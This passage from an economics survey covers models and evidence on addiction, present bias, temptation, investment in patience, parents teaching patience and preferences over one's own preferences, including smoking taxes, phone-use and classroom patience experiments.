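where H is the later harm from a packet and m is the extra smoking that each unit of stock causes. From the value of the years of life that smokers lose, Gruber and Koszegi put H at \$30.45. With φ = 0.9, the smoker ignores about \$3 of that. If β is 1, d is 0.6 and m is 0.7 (all measured by the month), the fraction is 0.56 and the tax is \$1.70. It is less than \$3 because she already smokes a little less in order to restrain her later selves. A naive smoker does not foresee how much she will smoke and needs a higher tax.

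These figures depend heavily on φ, which nobody has estimated from the tax data. The case for a φ below 1 rests on other evidence. In one study of ways to quit, for example, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Someone who keeps to her plans would gain nothing from such a commitment.

Smokers also predict their own smoking poorly. Among American high-school seniors who smoked more than a packet a day, 74% of those who had expected to stop within five years were still smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue. This fits naive present bias and projection bias equally well. Repeated failures to quit are also ambiguous, since a time-consistent smoker might try occasionally in the hope that quitting will be easy this time. Gruber and Koszegi reply that smokers seem to learn too slowly for this explanation to be plausible,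 since 54% of serious attempts fail within a week and the average smoker makes one every eight and a half months.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) conclude in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* that, in realistic settings, present bias is a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only when people are at least partly unaware of their bias.

Later researchers have tried to detect naive present bias with the regression itself. If the stock takes more than a year to fade, past and future prices enter the equation alongside past and future consumption. For a time-consistent smoker, the ratio of future to past effects should equal β for both prices and consumption, which makes a test possible. Pierani and Tiezzi (2012), in *Revealed Bounded Rationality*, used grouped data on Italian households and found that smokers looked ahead but were time-inconsistent. But Pierani and Tiezzi (2017),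 in *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, could not reject consistency with data on individual Italians, and neither could Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021), in *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, with a panel of Russian smokers.

When the estimates are noisy, failing to reject consistency is weak support for it. The Russian test also covers only naive smokers. A sophisticated smoker plays a game against her later selves, which leads to a different equation, so the test could miss her inconsistency.

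### Temptation and cues

Present bias divides a person into successive selves who disagree. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a way to explain self-control problems without this division in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). A person in their model has preferences over menus, meaning the sets of options she will later face. The value of a menu A is

$$W(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y),$$

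where u measures what she would choose if she could commit herself and v measures temptation. Suppose that an evening without cigarettes has u = 5 and v = 0, and an evening of smoking has u = 2 and v = 2. With no cigarettes in the house, the evening is worth 5. With cigarettes in the house she still doesn't smoke, since 5 exceeds 2 + 2, but resisting them costs her 2 and the evening is worth only 3. She would pay up to 2 to have them removed, although she was never going to smoke them. If v for smoking were 4, she would give in and the evening would be worth 2.

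That wish for a smaller menu distinguishes temptation from present bias, because a sophisticated present-biased woman pays to remove cigarettes only if she expects to smoke them. In *Harmful Addiction* (2007), Gul and Pesendorfer call consumption compulsive when it differs from what a person would have chosen if able to commit in advance, and call a good addictive when consuming it makes later consumption more compulsive. They find that drug taxes lower the user's welfare, because a tax makes giving in more expensive without removing the temptation. They also find that prohibition may raise the user's welfare, because a ban that works removes the option.

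Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, treat some drug use as a mistake. (They published a revised model in 2004.) In a calm or "cold" state, a person decides whether to use the drug, try to abstain or enter a clinic, and she weighs all the consequences correctly. But a cue such as a familiar bar may put her into a "hot" state, in which she thinks of little besides the high and always takes the drug. If s is her level of addiction and $p_s$ the chance that a cue sets her off, trying to abstain is worth

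$$V_s^A = (1-p_s)\left[u_s + \beta V_{s-1}\right] + p_s\left[u_s + b_s + \beta V_{s+1}\right],$$

where $u_s$ is her utility without the drug and $b_s$ the immediate pleasure it adds. The chance of a hot state rises with s, and someone who has ever used the drug can never return to the level of someone who has not.

Bernheim and Rangel's model, in which cues can trigger a hot state, explains why addicts often stay clean for a while but seldom for good, which is hard to explain with the other models. If cues trigger a hot state in 5% of weeks, someone who always intends to abstain has an 81% chance of lasting four weeks but only a 7% chance of lasting a year. The model may also explain why so many soldiers gave up heroin after leaving Vietnam, since they left the cues behind. Bernheim and Rangel list nine facts about addiction, including relapse after exposure to cues and addicts' reports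 that they knew they were making a mistake, and argue that no rival model explains them all. The comparison somewhat favours their own model, because they built it with those facts in mind.

Bernheim and Rangel's model assumes that a person in the hot state takes the drug whatever it costs, so prices affect her only through decisions she makes while calm. A tax therefore cannot prevent her mistakes, and it takes money from her when she makes them. For this reason, Bernheim and Rangel rank a free market above taxation in an idealized economy with no enforcement costs. Of the legal regimes they compare, they rank highest the one in which users must order the drug one period in advance, because a calm person then decides whether it will be available. The case against taxation depends on the assumption about the hot state. If even some hot-state use responds to price, a tax could prevent some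 of the mistakes.

| Model | What the person chooses | When she would pay to lose an option |
|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | A lifetime plan, which she keeps | Never |
| Present bias, naive | Today's use and a plan she will not keep | Never |
| Present bias, sophisticated | Today's use, given what later selves will do | When she expects to give in |
| Temptation | A menu, then an option from it | Even when she expects to resist |
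| Cue-triggered mistakes | Use, abstinence or a clinic, while calm | When a cue might set her off |

### An experiment with phones

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) tested several of these ideas in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They promised some randomly chosen participants \$50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. Others could use the app to set their own daily time limits, but were not paid to do so.

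The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. In the three weeks after it ended, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. So the apps are habit-forming. The researchers had announced the payment three weeks ahead, which gave participants a reason to cut down early, but they did so only slightly, if at all. The smokers in the birth records responded much more clearly to a future price.

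The screen-time limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. A rational addict would have no use for them. Some participants may have treated the limits as reminders rather than restraints, and people who join a study about screen time may want to please the researchers. But the effect lasted for months. Participants also tended to use their phones more than they predicted, which suggests they only partly foresaw the problem.

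Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then fitted a model with both habit and temptation to these results and estimated that people would use the apps 31% less if they had no self-control problems. This is about twice the 16% effect of the limits, which is plausible if people who underestimate the problem set their limits too loosely and if each lapse strengthens the habit. However, the 31% is calculated from the model, while the experiment measured the 16%.

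### After the lockdown

A temporary shock offers another way to study self-control. In *Hysteresis in Addictive Consumption Depends on Time Preferences*, Massin, Nguyen-Van and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,038 people in France in late summer and autumn 2021. They asked how much people had smoked, drunk and used screens for leisure in January 2020, in May 2020 during the first lockdown, and in September 2021. Hysteresis here means that a change during the lockdown persisted after the lockdown ended. The working paper was later published in *Theory and Decision* (May 2026).

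To measure time preference, the researchers gave each person €40 to divide between two dates a month apart, and added 20% to whatever they left for the later date. Each person then made the same choice with both dates a month later. The researchers classed people as present-biased if they took more at the earlier date in the first choice than in the second.

Massin and colleagues found hysteresis for all three goods. This fits rational addiction, in which a temporary shock can have lasting effects. Among smokers, however, the change persisted most in those with present bias, and those with the opposite bias tended to avoid hysteresis. The 1988 model cannot produce this difference because it assumes a consistent planner, who has neither bias.

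The evidence has several weaknesses. People had to remember how much they smoked more than a year earlier, and someone who assumes that her habits have not changed will report persistence where there was none. Even the earlier payment was days or weeks away, so the task could miss a preference for immediate money. The link with time preference appeared only for tobacco. Earlier studies consistently found that smokers discount the future heavily, but their findings on present bias were mixed.

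### Rogeberg's objection

Ole Rogeberg's *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004) argues that rational addiction theory makes wildly inaccurate assumptions about choice, that its supporters justify these assumptions selectively with ad hoc stories, and that the theory cannot be falsified. Rogeberg particularly objects to economists who treat it as a possibly true account of addicts' lives and use it to draw conclusions about addicts' welfare.

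The usual defence of rational addiction is that a model should be judged by its predictions. In Milton Friedman's example, an expert billiard player plays as if he knew the equations of motion. Smokers may likewise behave as if they had planned their addiction. The model explains why smoking responds more to prices in the long run than in the short run, why permanent taxes reduce smoking more than temporary ones and why people react to a tax before they pay it.

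Rogeberg's charge that the theory cannot be falsified is too strong. If the mothers in the birth records had ignored the announced taxes, that would have counted against the theory, although a defender could have blamed weak craving. But the defence supports using the model only for forecasting. A finance ministry can use it to estimate how quickly revenue from a cigarette tax will shrink, whether or not smokers have a plan. To judge whether the tax helps smokers, however, the ministry needs to know if they have one, because present-biased smokers react to prices in nearly the same way as smokers with a plan but would benefit from a higher tax.

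Smokers' responses to announced taxes can rule out the possibility that they never think beyond today, but can't distinguish a smoker who is carrying out her plan from one who already expects to break it next week. Researchers could learn more by offering smokers a binding limit on their smoking a week in advance, at a small price, and then offering to sell them a way out on the day. A consistent planner would refuse the limit, while a smoker who knows she is present-biased might buy it and later pay to escape it.

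## Investing in patience, one's own and one's children's

Most of the models so far treat a person's patience as given. Becker and Mulligan (1997) instead modelled a consumer who discounts the future but can spend resources to discount it less. She might pay for schooling, or spend time with her ageing parents to picture her own old age.

### Buying a higher discount factor

In a version with two periods, a woman divides her wealth W between consumption now, consumption later and an amount m that she spends on becoming more patient. With an interest rate of r, she chooses all three to maximize

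$$u(c_0)+\beta(m)\,u(c_1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_0+\frac{c_1}{1+r}+m=W.$$

The discount factor β rises with m, but each further unit of spending adds less. One more unit costs her some consumption today, which is worth $u'(c_0)$, and raises the weight on her future by $\beta'(m)$. Her best plan therefore satisfies

$$\beta'(m)\,u(c_1)=u'(c_0),\qquad u'(c_0)=(1+r)\,\beta(m)\,u'(c_1).$$

The second condition is the ordinary rule for saving. The first is unusual because it contains all of her future utility, $u(c_1)$, not just the utility of a little more consumption. The better her future, the more she gains by caring about it. Patience also makes her save more, which improves her future and gives her another reason to be patient.

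Wealth therefore makes people patient. Suppose that utility is the square root of consumption, the interest rate is zero and a payment of 10 raises β from 0.5 to 0.6. A woman with 100 does not pay, because her best plan is worth 11.2 without the payment and 11.1 with it. A woman with 200 pays, because the payment raises the value of her best plan from 15.8 to 16.1. She then saves 26% of the rest instead of 20%. She has twice the poorer woman's wealth but consumes two and a half times as much in the second period, 50 rather than 20. Chakrabarty (2002), in *Poverty traps and Growth in a model of Endogenous Time Preference*, found that an economy can settle at several different levels, some of which resemble poverty traps.

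A longer life also increases the incentive to invest in patience. If every future period yields a utility of 8, raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.8 to discounted utility for someone with one period left, 2.4 for someone with three and 4 for someone who lives for ever. If the increase in β requires giving up 2 units of current utility, only people with at least three periods ahead of them will make the investment. A harmful addiction reduces the incentive to invest because it lowers future utility.

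As Luhrmann, Serra-Garcia and Winter summarize the argument, schooling makes it easier to appreciate the future because children at school hear about the problems of adult life and practise working through situations they have not yet met.

Becker and Mulligan claimed that most of the evidence on consumption, savings and inequality agreed with their predictions. But patient people would save more and stay in school longer even if nobody could change how patient they are, so a correlation between patience and wealth or schooling only weakly supports the model. An experiment that changes people's schooling is much more informative.

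### The discount factor that approves the purchase

Suppose a woman's future utility will be 8 whatever she does, and raising β, the weight she puts on that utility, from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers her current utility by 0.5. In Becker and Mulligan's model she should raise it, because the weighted value of her future utility rises from 4 to 4.8, which is more than the 0.5 she loses now.

But this calculation values each option with the β that comes with it. If she uses the same β for both, the gain disappears.

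| β used to judge | Without the investment | With the investment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each option by its own β | 4.0 | 4.3 | +0.3 |
| The old β, 0.5, for both | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| The new β, 0.6, for both | 4.8 | 4.3 | −0.5 |

Her later self views the investment no more favourably than her present self does, because it used up 0.5 and changed nothing else that happens to her. The opera-goer's later self, by contrast, was glad of the season ticket.

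When greater patience changes how much a person saves, it can be worth buying even if she judges both plans by the same β, but only at a lower price. The woman with 200 would pay up to 16 to raise her β from 0.5 to 0.6 if she judged each plan by its own β. If she judged both by the old β, she would refuse the change even for free, because it would make her save too much. If she judged both by the new β, the better saving would be worth about 1.2 to her, far less than the 10 she paid.

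Stigler and Becker's method offers a defence. The whole objective is a fixed function of three goods, $c_0$, $c_1$ and m, and a person may like the combination of a good future and a strong concern for it. The gain of 0.3 is real by that metapreference, but it is hard to say when she receives it. Her second-period utility is 8 in either case, and she is worse off by 0.5 in the first period.

### Why the zero point of utility matters

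Now suppose her future utility is −8. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 would change the future's contribution from −4 to −4.8, so she would not do it even if it required no sacrifice. She would give up as much as 0.8 units of present utility to lower β to 0.4. A woman who expects a painful old age would thus try to care less about it and would save less, even though money might be worth more to her then than at any other time.

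The difference between 8 and −8 may reflect only where the economist puts zero on the utility scale. With a fixed β, subtracting 16 from the utility of every period does not affect any choice, because it lowers the value of every plan by the same amount. When the woman chooses β, the subtraction lowers the value of her plan by 16(1 + β), and she can reduce that loss by becoming less patient. In the example she invests only if her future utility is above 5, so adding a constant can reverse her decision.

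Even the unit of measurement can matter. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, a woman who will consume 500 euros has a future utility of 6.2. Measured in thousands of euros, the same consumption gives −0.7, and the model then implies that she should invest in caring less about the future rather than in patience.

Schumacher (2006), in *On Optimality, Endogenous Discounting and Wealth Accumulation*, found a dilemma in a related model where the discount rate depends on wealth. The results make intuitive sense only if utility is positive, but the usual check that a path is optimal (concavity of a function called the Hamiltonian) requires utility to be negative. Schumacher (2011), in *Endogenous discounting and the domain of the felicity function*, argues that such models should allow only positive utility, and notes that various articles had relied on conditions that make it negative.

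Restricting utility to positive numbers keeps the model's results sensible, but it does not establish what zero utility means for a real person. Setting β to zero has the same effect as setting future utility to zero, so zero must represent a future that a person could disregard without gain or loss. Being dead or unconscious is a natural candidate. On that scale, most people's futures probably have positive utility and some do not, and the model still implies that people whose futures have negative utility are better off disregarding them.

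### A new taste or a clearer view

Whether that advice is absurd depends on what the woman's investment changes. It may give her a new taste, a stronger concern for her later self, or it may help her see the future more vividly when she has cared about that self all along.

Before this model, the economist Arthur Pigou had already linked impatience to vividness, blaming it on a "defective" telescopic faculty that makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. *Constrained Optimal Discounting* (Noor and Takeoka, 2026) cites experiments by Hal Hershfield and colleagues in which people who saw computer-generated images of their future selves saved more. If impatience is a defect of sight, there is a correct weight on the future by which to judge a change in patience. Suppose the woman with 200 would give her future a weight of 0.9 if she could see it properly. By that standard, raising β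 from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth about 7 to her, because it brings her saving closer to what she would then want.

This is less than the 16 she is willing to pay in Becker and Mulligan's model, and the difference suggests that the model, taken literally, describes someone choosing a taste rather than correcting an error. She already knows exactly what she will consume and how much she will enjoy it, so she has no fact to discover. A person with a faulty telescope has a reason to repair it even when the view is unpleasant, because she can prepare for what she sees, but the woman in the model pays only when her future is pleasant.

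The talk of vividness could still make sense as a description of anticipation, if the extra 0.8 is pleasure she feels today when she looks forward to next year. It would then make sense to dwell on a holiday and avoid thinking about a trip to the dentist, and the zero point would be the outlook that leaves her mood unchanged. But that pleasure is part of her present utility, so her concern for future utility need not have changed. An economist could distinguish these readings by testing whether people will pay to picture a bad future that they can still do something about.

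### Patience as costly empathy

Noor and Takeoka replaced spending on patience with mental effort. In their earlier "costly empathy" model, a person who considers a stream of consumption x has to imagine herself in the position of each future self. She values the stream at

$$U(x)=u(x_0)+\sum_{t\ge1}D_x(t)\,u(x_t),$$

and the weights $D_x(t)$, which lie between 0 and 1, solve a problem of their own:

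$$D_x=\arg\max_{D}\sum_{t\ge1}\left[D(t)\,u(x_t)-C_t(D(t))\right].$$

$C_t$ is the mental cost of caring about the self t periods away. The agent raises the weight $D(t)$ on each future self until its marginal cost equals that self's utility, $u(x_t)=C_t'(D(t))$. This is almost Becker and Mulligan's condition, except that the weights now depend on the stream she is considering. The cost affects the weights, but she does not subtract it when she values the stream.

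Suppose the cost is 5D², so that the weight is one tenth of the future utility. A reward worth 4 next period gets a weight of 0.4 and counts for 1.6, so she prefers 2 now. If both rewards double, the weight rises to 0.8 and the later reward of 8 counts for 6.4, so she prefers it to 4 now. Many experiments have found this "magnitude effect", in which people are more patient about large rewards than small ones. A fixed inconvenience from waiting, such as a second trip to collect the money, would also produce it.

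The 2026 paper limits the total effort a person can spend on any one stream of rewards to K. Let K be 2. Offered 3.5 now or 6 two periods from now, she gives the later reward a weight of 0.6, which takes 1.8 units of effort. She waits because the later reward then counts for 3.6, more than the 3.5 now. If a reward of 6 in the next period is added to both options, her choice should not change, since the addition is the same. But if she waits, she now has two future selves to care about and only enough effort to give each a weight of 0.45. Waiting is then worth 5.4 and taking the 3.5 now is worth 7.1, so she takes the 3.5. With unlimited effort she would still have waited, so Noor and Takeoka propose to detect the limit by looking for such reversals.

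The 2026 model's prediction about age differs from Becker and Mulligan's. In Becker and Mulligan's model, a long life gives the consumer more reason to invest in patience. In the 2026 model, it also gives her more future selves among whom to divide her limited empathy, so people can become more patient as they age and have fewer selves left to imagine. A larger K doesn't always lead to more saving either. All her selves have the larger capacity, which can make them disagree more, and a self who foresees this may save less.

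Some evidence supports the idea that patience takes effort. Noor and Takeoka cite experiments in which people became more impatient when they had a second mental task, and others in which imagining specific future events made people discount less. They do not claim that imagining the future is the main use of mental effort, since resisting temptation may take more.

Noor and Takeoka assume that utility is never negative and that consuming nothing gives zero utility, and they point out that this is more than a normalization. If future utility were negative, the person would give it the lowest weight she could without effort.

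### Parents who choose for someone else

Most people begin forming their patience in childhood. *Saving and attitudes to the future* (2023), a TIAA Institute paper, points out that families spend many years trying to influence children's personalities, through schooling or through parents' time and effort. A parent who teaches patience is choosing tastes for another person, and she can judge the result by the child's utility function or her own.

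Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti first studied parents who judge a child's life using the child's own β, the weight the child puts on later life. In their 2008 paper on the "spirit of capitalism", altruistic parents decide how much patience to teach based on the life they expect the child to lead. A craftsman's income rises steeply with experience, while a labourer's stays flat. Suppose later life will be worth 10 units of utility to the craftsman's child and 6 to the labourer's. Raising β by 0.1 then adds 1 unit for the first child and 0.6 for the second, so if the effort of teaching uses up 0.8 units, only the craftsman teaches. Doepke and Zilibotti used this to explain why pre-industrial craftsmen valued thrift and landowners cultivated leisure, and why craftsmen gained so much when industry began to reward patient investment. Because the parents use a different β for each possible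 child, their calculation depends on the zero point of the utility scale, just as Becker and Mulligan's does.

In papers from 2000 and 2001, Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier instead assumed "imperfect empathy", meaning that parents care about their children but judge the children's choices by the parents' own tastes. If parents and children face the same options, every parent wants a child like herself, because a child with other tastes will choose things the parent ranks lower.

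Let q be the share of patient people in a town. A patient parent succeeds in passing on her patience with probability τ, which she can raise by effort. If she fails, the child copies a random adult, who is patient with probability q. The child therefore becomes patient with probability

$$P=\tau+(1-\tau)\,q.$$

If a patient child's life is better than an impatient child's by Δ in the parent's eyes, and effort costs C(τ), her best effort satisfies

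$$C'(\tau)=(1-q)\,\Delta.$$

With a cost of 4τ² and Δ = 4, this gives τ = (1 − q)/2. In a town where only a fifth of adults are patient, a patient mother sets τ at 0.4, and her child has a 52% chance of becoming patient. Where four fifths are patient, she relies more on the neighbours and sets τ at 0.1, which gives her child an 82% chance. Impatient parents do the same for impatience. If their Δ is 2, both groups make equal efforts when two thirds of the town is patient, and the shares then stay constant. Because parents work harder to pass on their tastes when they are in the minority, the model can explain why minorities keep their tastes for generations.

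Imperfect empathy seems more plausible for religion or cuisine than for patience. A present-biased father views his daughter's choices from a distance, as Strotz's Mr. Smith viewed 1960 and 1970, so he feels little of her temptation and may want her to be more patient than he is.

Doepke and Zilibotti combined the two motives in *Parenting with Style* (2017). Parents in the model put some weight on the child's utility as the child sees it (altruism) and some on their own view of what the child does (paternalism). They can influence the child's tastes or restrict her options. If a teenager would rather go out than study, for example, they can try to make her value studying more, or they can stop her from going out.

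| Parenting style | What the teenager does | Value by her tastes | Value by the parent's tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Goes out | 9 | 4 |
| Authoritarian | Studies because she must | 5 | 10 |
| Authoritative | Studies because she has come to want to | 7 | 10 |

Changing the teenager's tastes lowers the parent's payoff by 0.5. A parent who gives her own view a weight below 0.31 lets the teenager go out. With a weight between 0.31 and 0.75 she teaches the teenager to want to study, and above 0.75 she forces the teenager to study. If less depended on studying, the parent's payoff of 10 from it would fall, and parents would be permissive more often. Doepke and Zilibotti use this to explain why permissive parenting is more common in countries with little inequality. They also argue that restricting children becomes less attractive when children do better by choosing their own occupations.

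In the table, the 9 and 5 come from the teenager's old tastes and the 7 from her new ones. An altruistic parent who compares these numbers has the same problem with units as the opera-goer, and the teenager may later agree with whichever choice her parent made.

### Teaching patience in the classroom

Alan and Ertac (2017), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, tested whether teachers can make children more patient, as parents do in these models. They recruited teachers of nine- and ten-year-olds in 37 state schools in Istanbul and randomly assigned 15 schools to run a course in spring 2013, 10 to run it that autumn and 12 to a control group. Teachers spent at least two hours a week on the course for eight weeks. In one of its stories, a girl saving for a bicycle travels in a time machine to a future in which she has saved and another in which she has not. In another, twin sisters differ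 in patience, and the one who does not wait has no regrets. The aim was to make children think about the future before they decided, without telling them to be patient.

The children then took tests in which they chose when to receive toys and other small gifts. In the first, they chose between two gifts now and a larger number later. In the others, they divided five tokens between an earlier and a later date, and earned interest on the tokens they left for later. The table reports some of the effects, where a standard deviation (SD) is a measure of the normal spread in children's choices.

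| Time since the course | Choice | Control average | Effect of the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after | Gifts required to wait a week | Not given | 0.82 fewer (0.29 SD) |
| Up to 8 months | Tokens taken today, not in a week | 2.02 | 0.46 fewer (0.27 SD) |
| 6 months to a year, anonymous | Tokens taken today, not in a week | 2.23 | 0.64 to 0.72 fewer |
| 27 to 34 months | Tokens taken today, not in two weeks | 2.06 | 0.26 fewer (0.16 SD) |

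For the last test, Alan and Ertac traced 63% of the children to their middle schools. Children who had taken the course were as likely to be found as those who had not. When both dates were in the future, two and four weeks away, the effect was 0.23 SD. The children had different teachers by then, so it is unlikely that they were just trying to please someone. The effect had largely faded for children who had been weaker at school and for those whose choices had been inconsistent over time before the course.

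The course also reduced the share of children with a low grade for behaviour by about 10 percentage points, from 23% in the control group. This is the most useful result for readers who doubt that choices about toys matter, although the teachers who gave the grades had also taught the course. If closer contact had made teachers lenient, the effect might have varied with a teacher's seniority or years with the class, but Alan and Ertac found no sign that it did. In middle school, children who had taken the course did not describe themselves as more self-controlled or better behaved than the others.

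Alan and Ertac cite Becker and Mulligan's theory as a good fit for the course, but they do not claim to have changed time preferences. The children may have come to see patience as an admirable trait and waited to think well of themselves. Their attitudes to risk did not change, which rules out one alternative explanation. The course worked on imagination, which fits the vividness reading, but children would leave more tokens for later whether they now cared more about next week or pictured it more clearly.

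Lührmann, Serra-Garcia and Winter (2015), in *Financial Education and Intertemporal Choice in Adolescence*, found that a short course in financial education reduced present bias among German teenagers and made their choices more consistent with the law of demand. They suggest that the students understood the trade-offs better and considered the experimental payments together with their other money. Both changes can alter students' choices without altering their tastes.

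Age seems to matter a great deal. Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch (2023), in *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?*, randomly assigned 108 Ugandan villages to a one-day financial course or a control group. The participants were shopkeepers aged 16 to 82. Fifteen months later, the course had made young people considerably more patient and increased their saving, while adults were no more patient than before. The young people had not become better at financial arithmetic or more consistent over time, so the explanation for the German results does not easily apply to them.

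Kaiser and colleagues also combined eleven randomized trials of such courses. On average, the courses reduced impatience by 0.05 SD, and the true average could be zero. The effect was about 0.18 SD for primary-school children, declined with age, and was indistinguishable from zero for people in their twenties. It also seemed to fade about 20 months after a course, so the Istanbul children, who still differed from the control group after more than two years, may be unusual.

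These trials fit the models of parents better than Becker and Mulligan's model of an adult consumer, although a single day is a small investment and an adult who wanted to become more patient might choose a better method. The trials also assigned the courses at random, which makes the effects credible but means that participants didn't make the decision the theory is about. To test that decision, researchers would have to improve some people's prospects and see whether they then paid more for help in becoming patient.

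## Preferences over preferences and the choice of a worldview

A mother who teaches her son to be patient chooses tastes for someone else. People also have preferences over their own preferences, as when a smoker enjoys cigarettes but wishes she didn't.

Philosophers described preferences over preferences before economists modelled them. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that having them is part of being a person. Of two addicts with the same craving, an unwilling addict wants to act on a different desire, while a "wanton" doesn't care which desire he acts on. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1974 that someone who prefers smoking to abstaining can consistently wish she preferred abstaining, because that wish is about her preferences rather than about cigarettes. Amartya Sen suggested in 1977 that people rank whole preference rankings, so someone might act on a selfish ranking while placing a more moral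 one above it.

*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that data on people's preferences about their own preferences would help economists assess welfare, because the data would show what people value and who they want to become. Such data are hard to get because different preferences about a taste can accompany the same behavior. Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts, for example, both take the drug. An economist who doesn't want to rely on what they say needs to observe a choice that affects their tastes.

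### What a change of mind reveals

Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, looked for evidence in the order in which people change their minds. In their model an option is a list of attributes, and a person takes only some of them into account. An employer might compare candidates by experience and gender and ignore their education. Let $m_t$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks the attributes relevant at date t, and let $x\circ m_t$ be the option x with every irrelevant attribute set to zero. Then she ranks x at least as high as y whenever

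$$x\circ m_t \;\geq\; y\circ m_t .$$

The ranking ≥ of these filtered lists never changes, so it resembles a Stigler–Becker metapreference. Her tastes change only when $m_t$ does. Between dates she becomes aware of some attributes, $a_t$, and can make each of them relevant or irrelevant. From the set $R(m_t,a_t)$ of lists she can reach, she picks the best by another fixed ranking, ▷:

$$m_{t+1}=\max\big(R(m_t,a_t),\,\rhd\big).$$

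Boissonnet and his co-authors' term for ▷ is "meta-preference", but in the terms used here it is a preference over preferences.

Their main theorem states that a sequence of rankings fits this model if and only if it satisfies two axioms. Restricted Reversals requires that if two options look the same at two dates once the irrelevant attributes are set to zero, the person ranks them the same way at both. An employer who has stopped considering gender when hiring engineers must therefore stop considering it when hiring accountants. Acyclicity requires that a person not start considering an attribute again after dropping it unless something else has changed too. If the employer drops gender this year, she can bring it back next year only alongside another change, such as a new attribute like an affirmative action policy that makes gender matter for a different reason.

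Choices can violate the axioms, which answers the old complaint that a theory of changing tastes explains everything. But Acyclicity compares at least two changes, so someone who changes her mind only once satisfies it automatically. Boissonnet and colleagues give nudges and conformism as examples of changes that are not deliberate, yet an employer whose colleagues steadily push her in one direction would pass the test. Economists also usually can't observe which attributes a person was aware of. The proof assumes that she was aware of exactly those whose relevance changed, so the model doesn't explain why the relevance of the others stayed the same.

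In an earlier draft, Boissonnet and colleagues note that an experimenter can observe awareness by drawing people's attention to particular attributes, which makes the model easier to refute. They also describe two employers who are indifferent to a candidate's race. One considers race but thinks it has no effect on productivity, while the other refuses on principle to consider it. Their choices are indistinguishable until a new policy makes race matter. The first employer may then change her hiring, while the second may not.

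The 2022 revision of the paper also covers people who change their tastes to be more pleased with the available options. Suppose two voters have identical tastes and like strong convictions and dislike corruption. If only convictions are relevant, candidate R scores 9 and candidate D scores 4. If corruption is relevant too, R loses 6 and the honest D gains 1, which makes the scores 3 and 5. One voter watches a debate first, makes convictions relevant and favours R. When she later hears that R is corrupt, she ignores it, because taking it seriously would reduce the score of her best candidate from 9 to 5. The other voter hears about the corruption first and makes it relevant, because it gives her a candidate worth 1 instead of 0. After the debate she still prefers D. The two voters have learned the same things but favour different candidates. Neither foresees her later changes of mind, since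 people in this model look only one step ahead.

### Giving a successor her tastes

In *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice*, Hayashi (2024) begins by asking how a woman can want to acquire a taste for complex music. If she dislikes such music now, the life she would lead after acquiring the taste looks worse to her than her present one, and if she already likes it, she has nothing to acquire. Hayashi answers that she cares about the welfare of the person she will become, much as a parent cares about a child.

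At each date t, a self with tastes $\theta_t$ ranks combinations of her current consumption $c_t$, the life $z_{t+1}$ that follows, and the tastes $\theta_{t+1}$ of her successor. Her successor ranks similar combinations, so preferences over preferences could go on forever. Hayashi stops this regress by assuming a last period in which the self ranks only consumption, then works backwards to construct the earlier rankings.

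He imposes two axioms. Current Consumption Separability means that what she consumes today does not affect how she ranks her successor's possible lives and tastes. This rules out a habit as the reason for wanting a new taste. Dynamic Consistency means that once she has settled on her successor's tastes, she ranks the lives open to that successor exactly as the successor will. Hayashi proves that her preferences then have the form

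$$U_{\theta_t}(z_t)=W_{\theta_t}\Big(c_t,\;\varphi_{\theta_t\theta_{t+1}}\big(U_{\theta_{t+1}}(z_{t+1})\big)\Big).$$

The function φ rescales the successor's welfare into terms that the present self can use, and W combines the result with today's consumption. Suppose a woman likes folk music, and her successor would value her own life at 6 if she kept that taste and at 10 if she liked opera instead. If the woman accepts both numbers, she will give her successor the taste for opera, provided it costs little enough. If she counts an opera lover's welfare at half its value, the 10 becomes 5, which is less than 6, so she keeps her taste for folk music.

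The theorem lets an economist measure a wish about tastes by asking how much consumption a person would give up to change her successor's tastes. But the economist can't infer her reasons from that amount. Hayashi shows that an observer cannot separate the scale of the successor's utility from how the present self rescales it. For example, a woman who refuses opera lessons may think that opera lovers lead duller lives than they claim, or she may care less about a successor so unlike herself.

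Hayashi sets φ aside in his two applications by assuming that the agent accepts her successor's utility as it stands. The application to patience gives a version of Becker and Mulligan's model, with the same problem of where to set the zero of utility. The application to music treats a taste as a kind of capital that the agent can build up by giving up other consumption.

### Choosing next year's worldview

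Dynamic Consistency is a strong assumption. A woman who despises opera might give her successor a love of it and still be sorry to think of her sitting there. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, allow for that disagreement. People in their model adopt worldviews, which are ways of judging experiences. Each period a person chooses the worldview she will hold in the next, knowing that she will then act on it. If she holds worldview i now, and worldview j would lead her to do x, she values the coming period at

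$$(1-\lambda)\,u_j(x)+\lambda\,u_i(x).$$

She values every later period in the same way and discounts it by β. The weight she gives to her anticipated worldview, 1 − λ, is her mindset flexibility.

Suppose the opera-goer has stronger views than before. She can judge an evening by its company (worldview 1) or by its art (worldview 2).

| Worldview | Folk club (act 1) | Opera (act 2) |
|---|---|---|
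| 1. Company | 6 | 1 |
| 2. Art | 3 | 10 |

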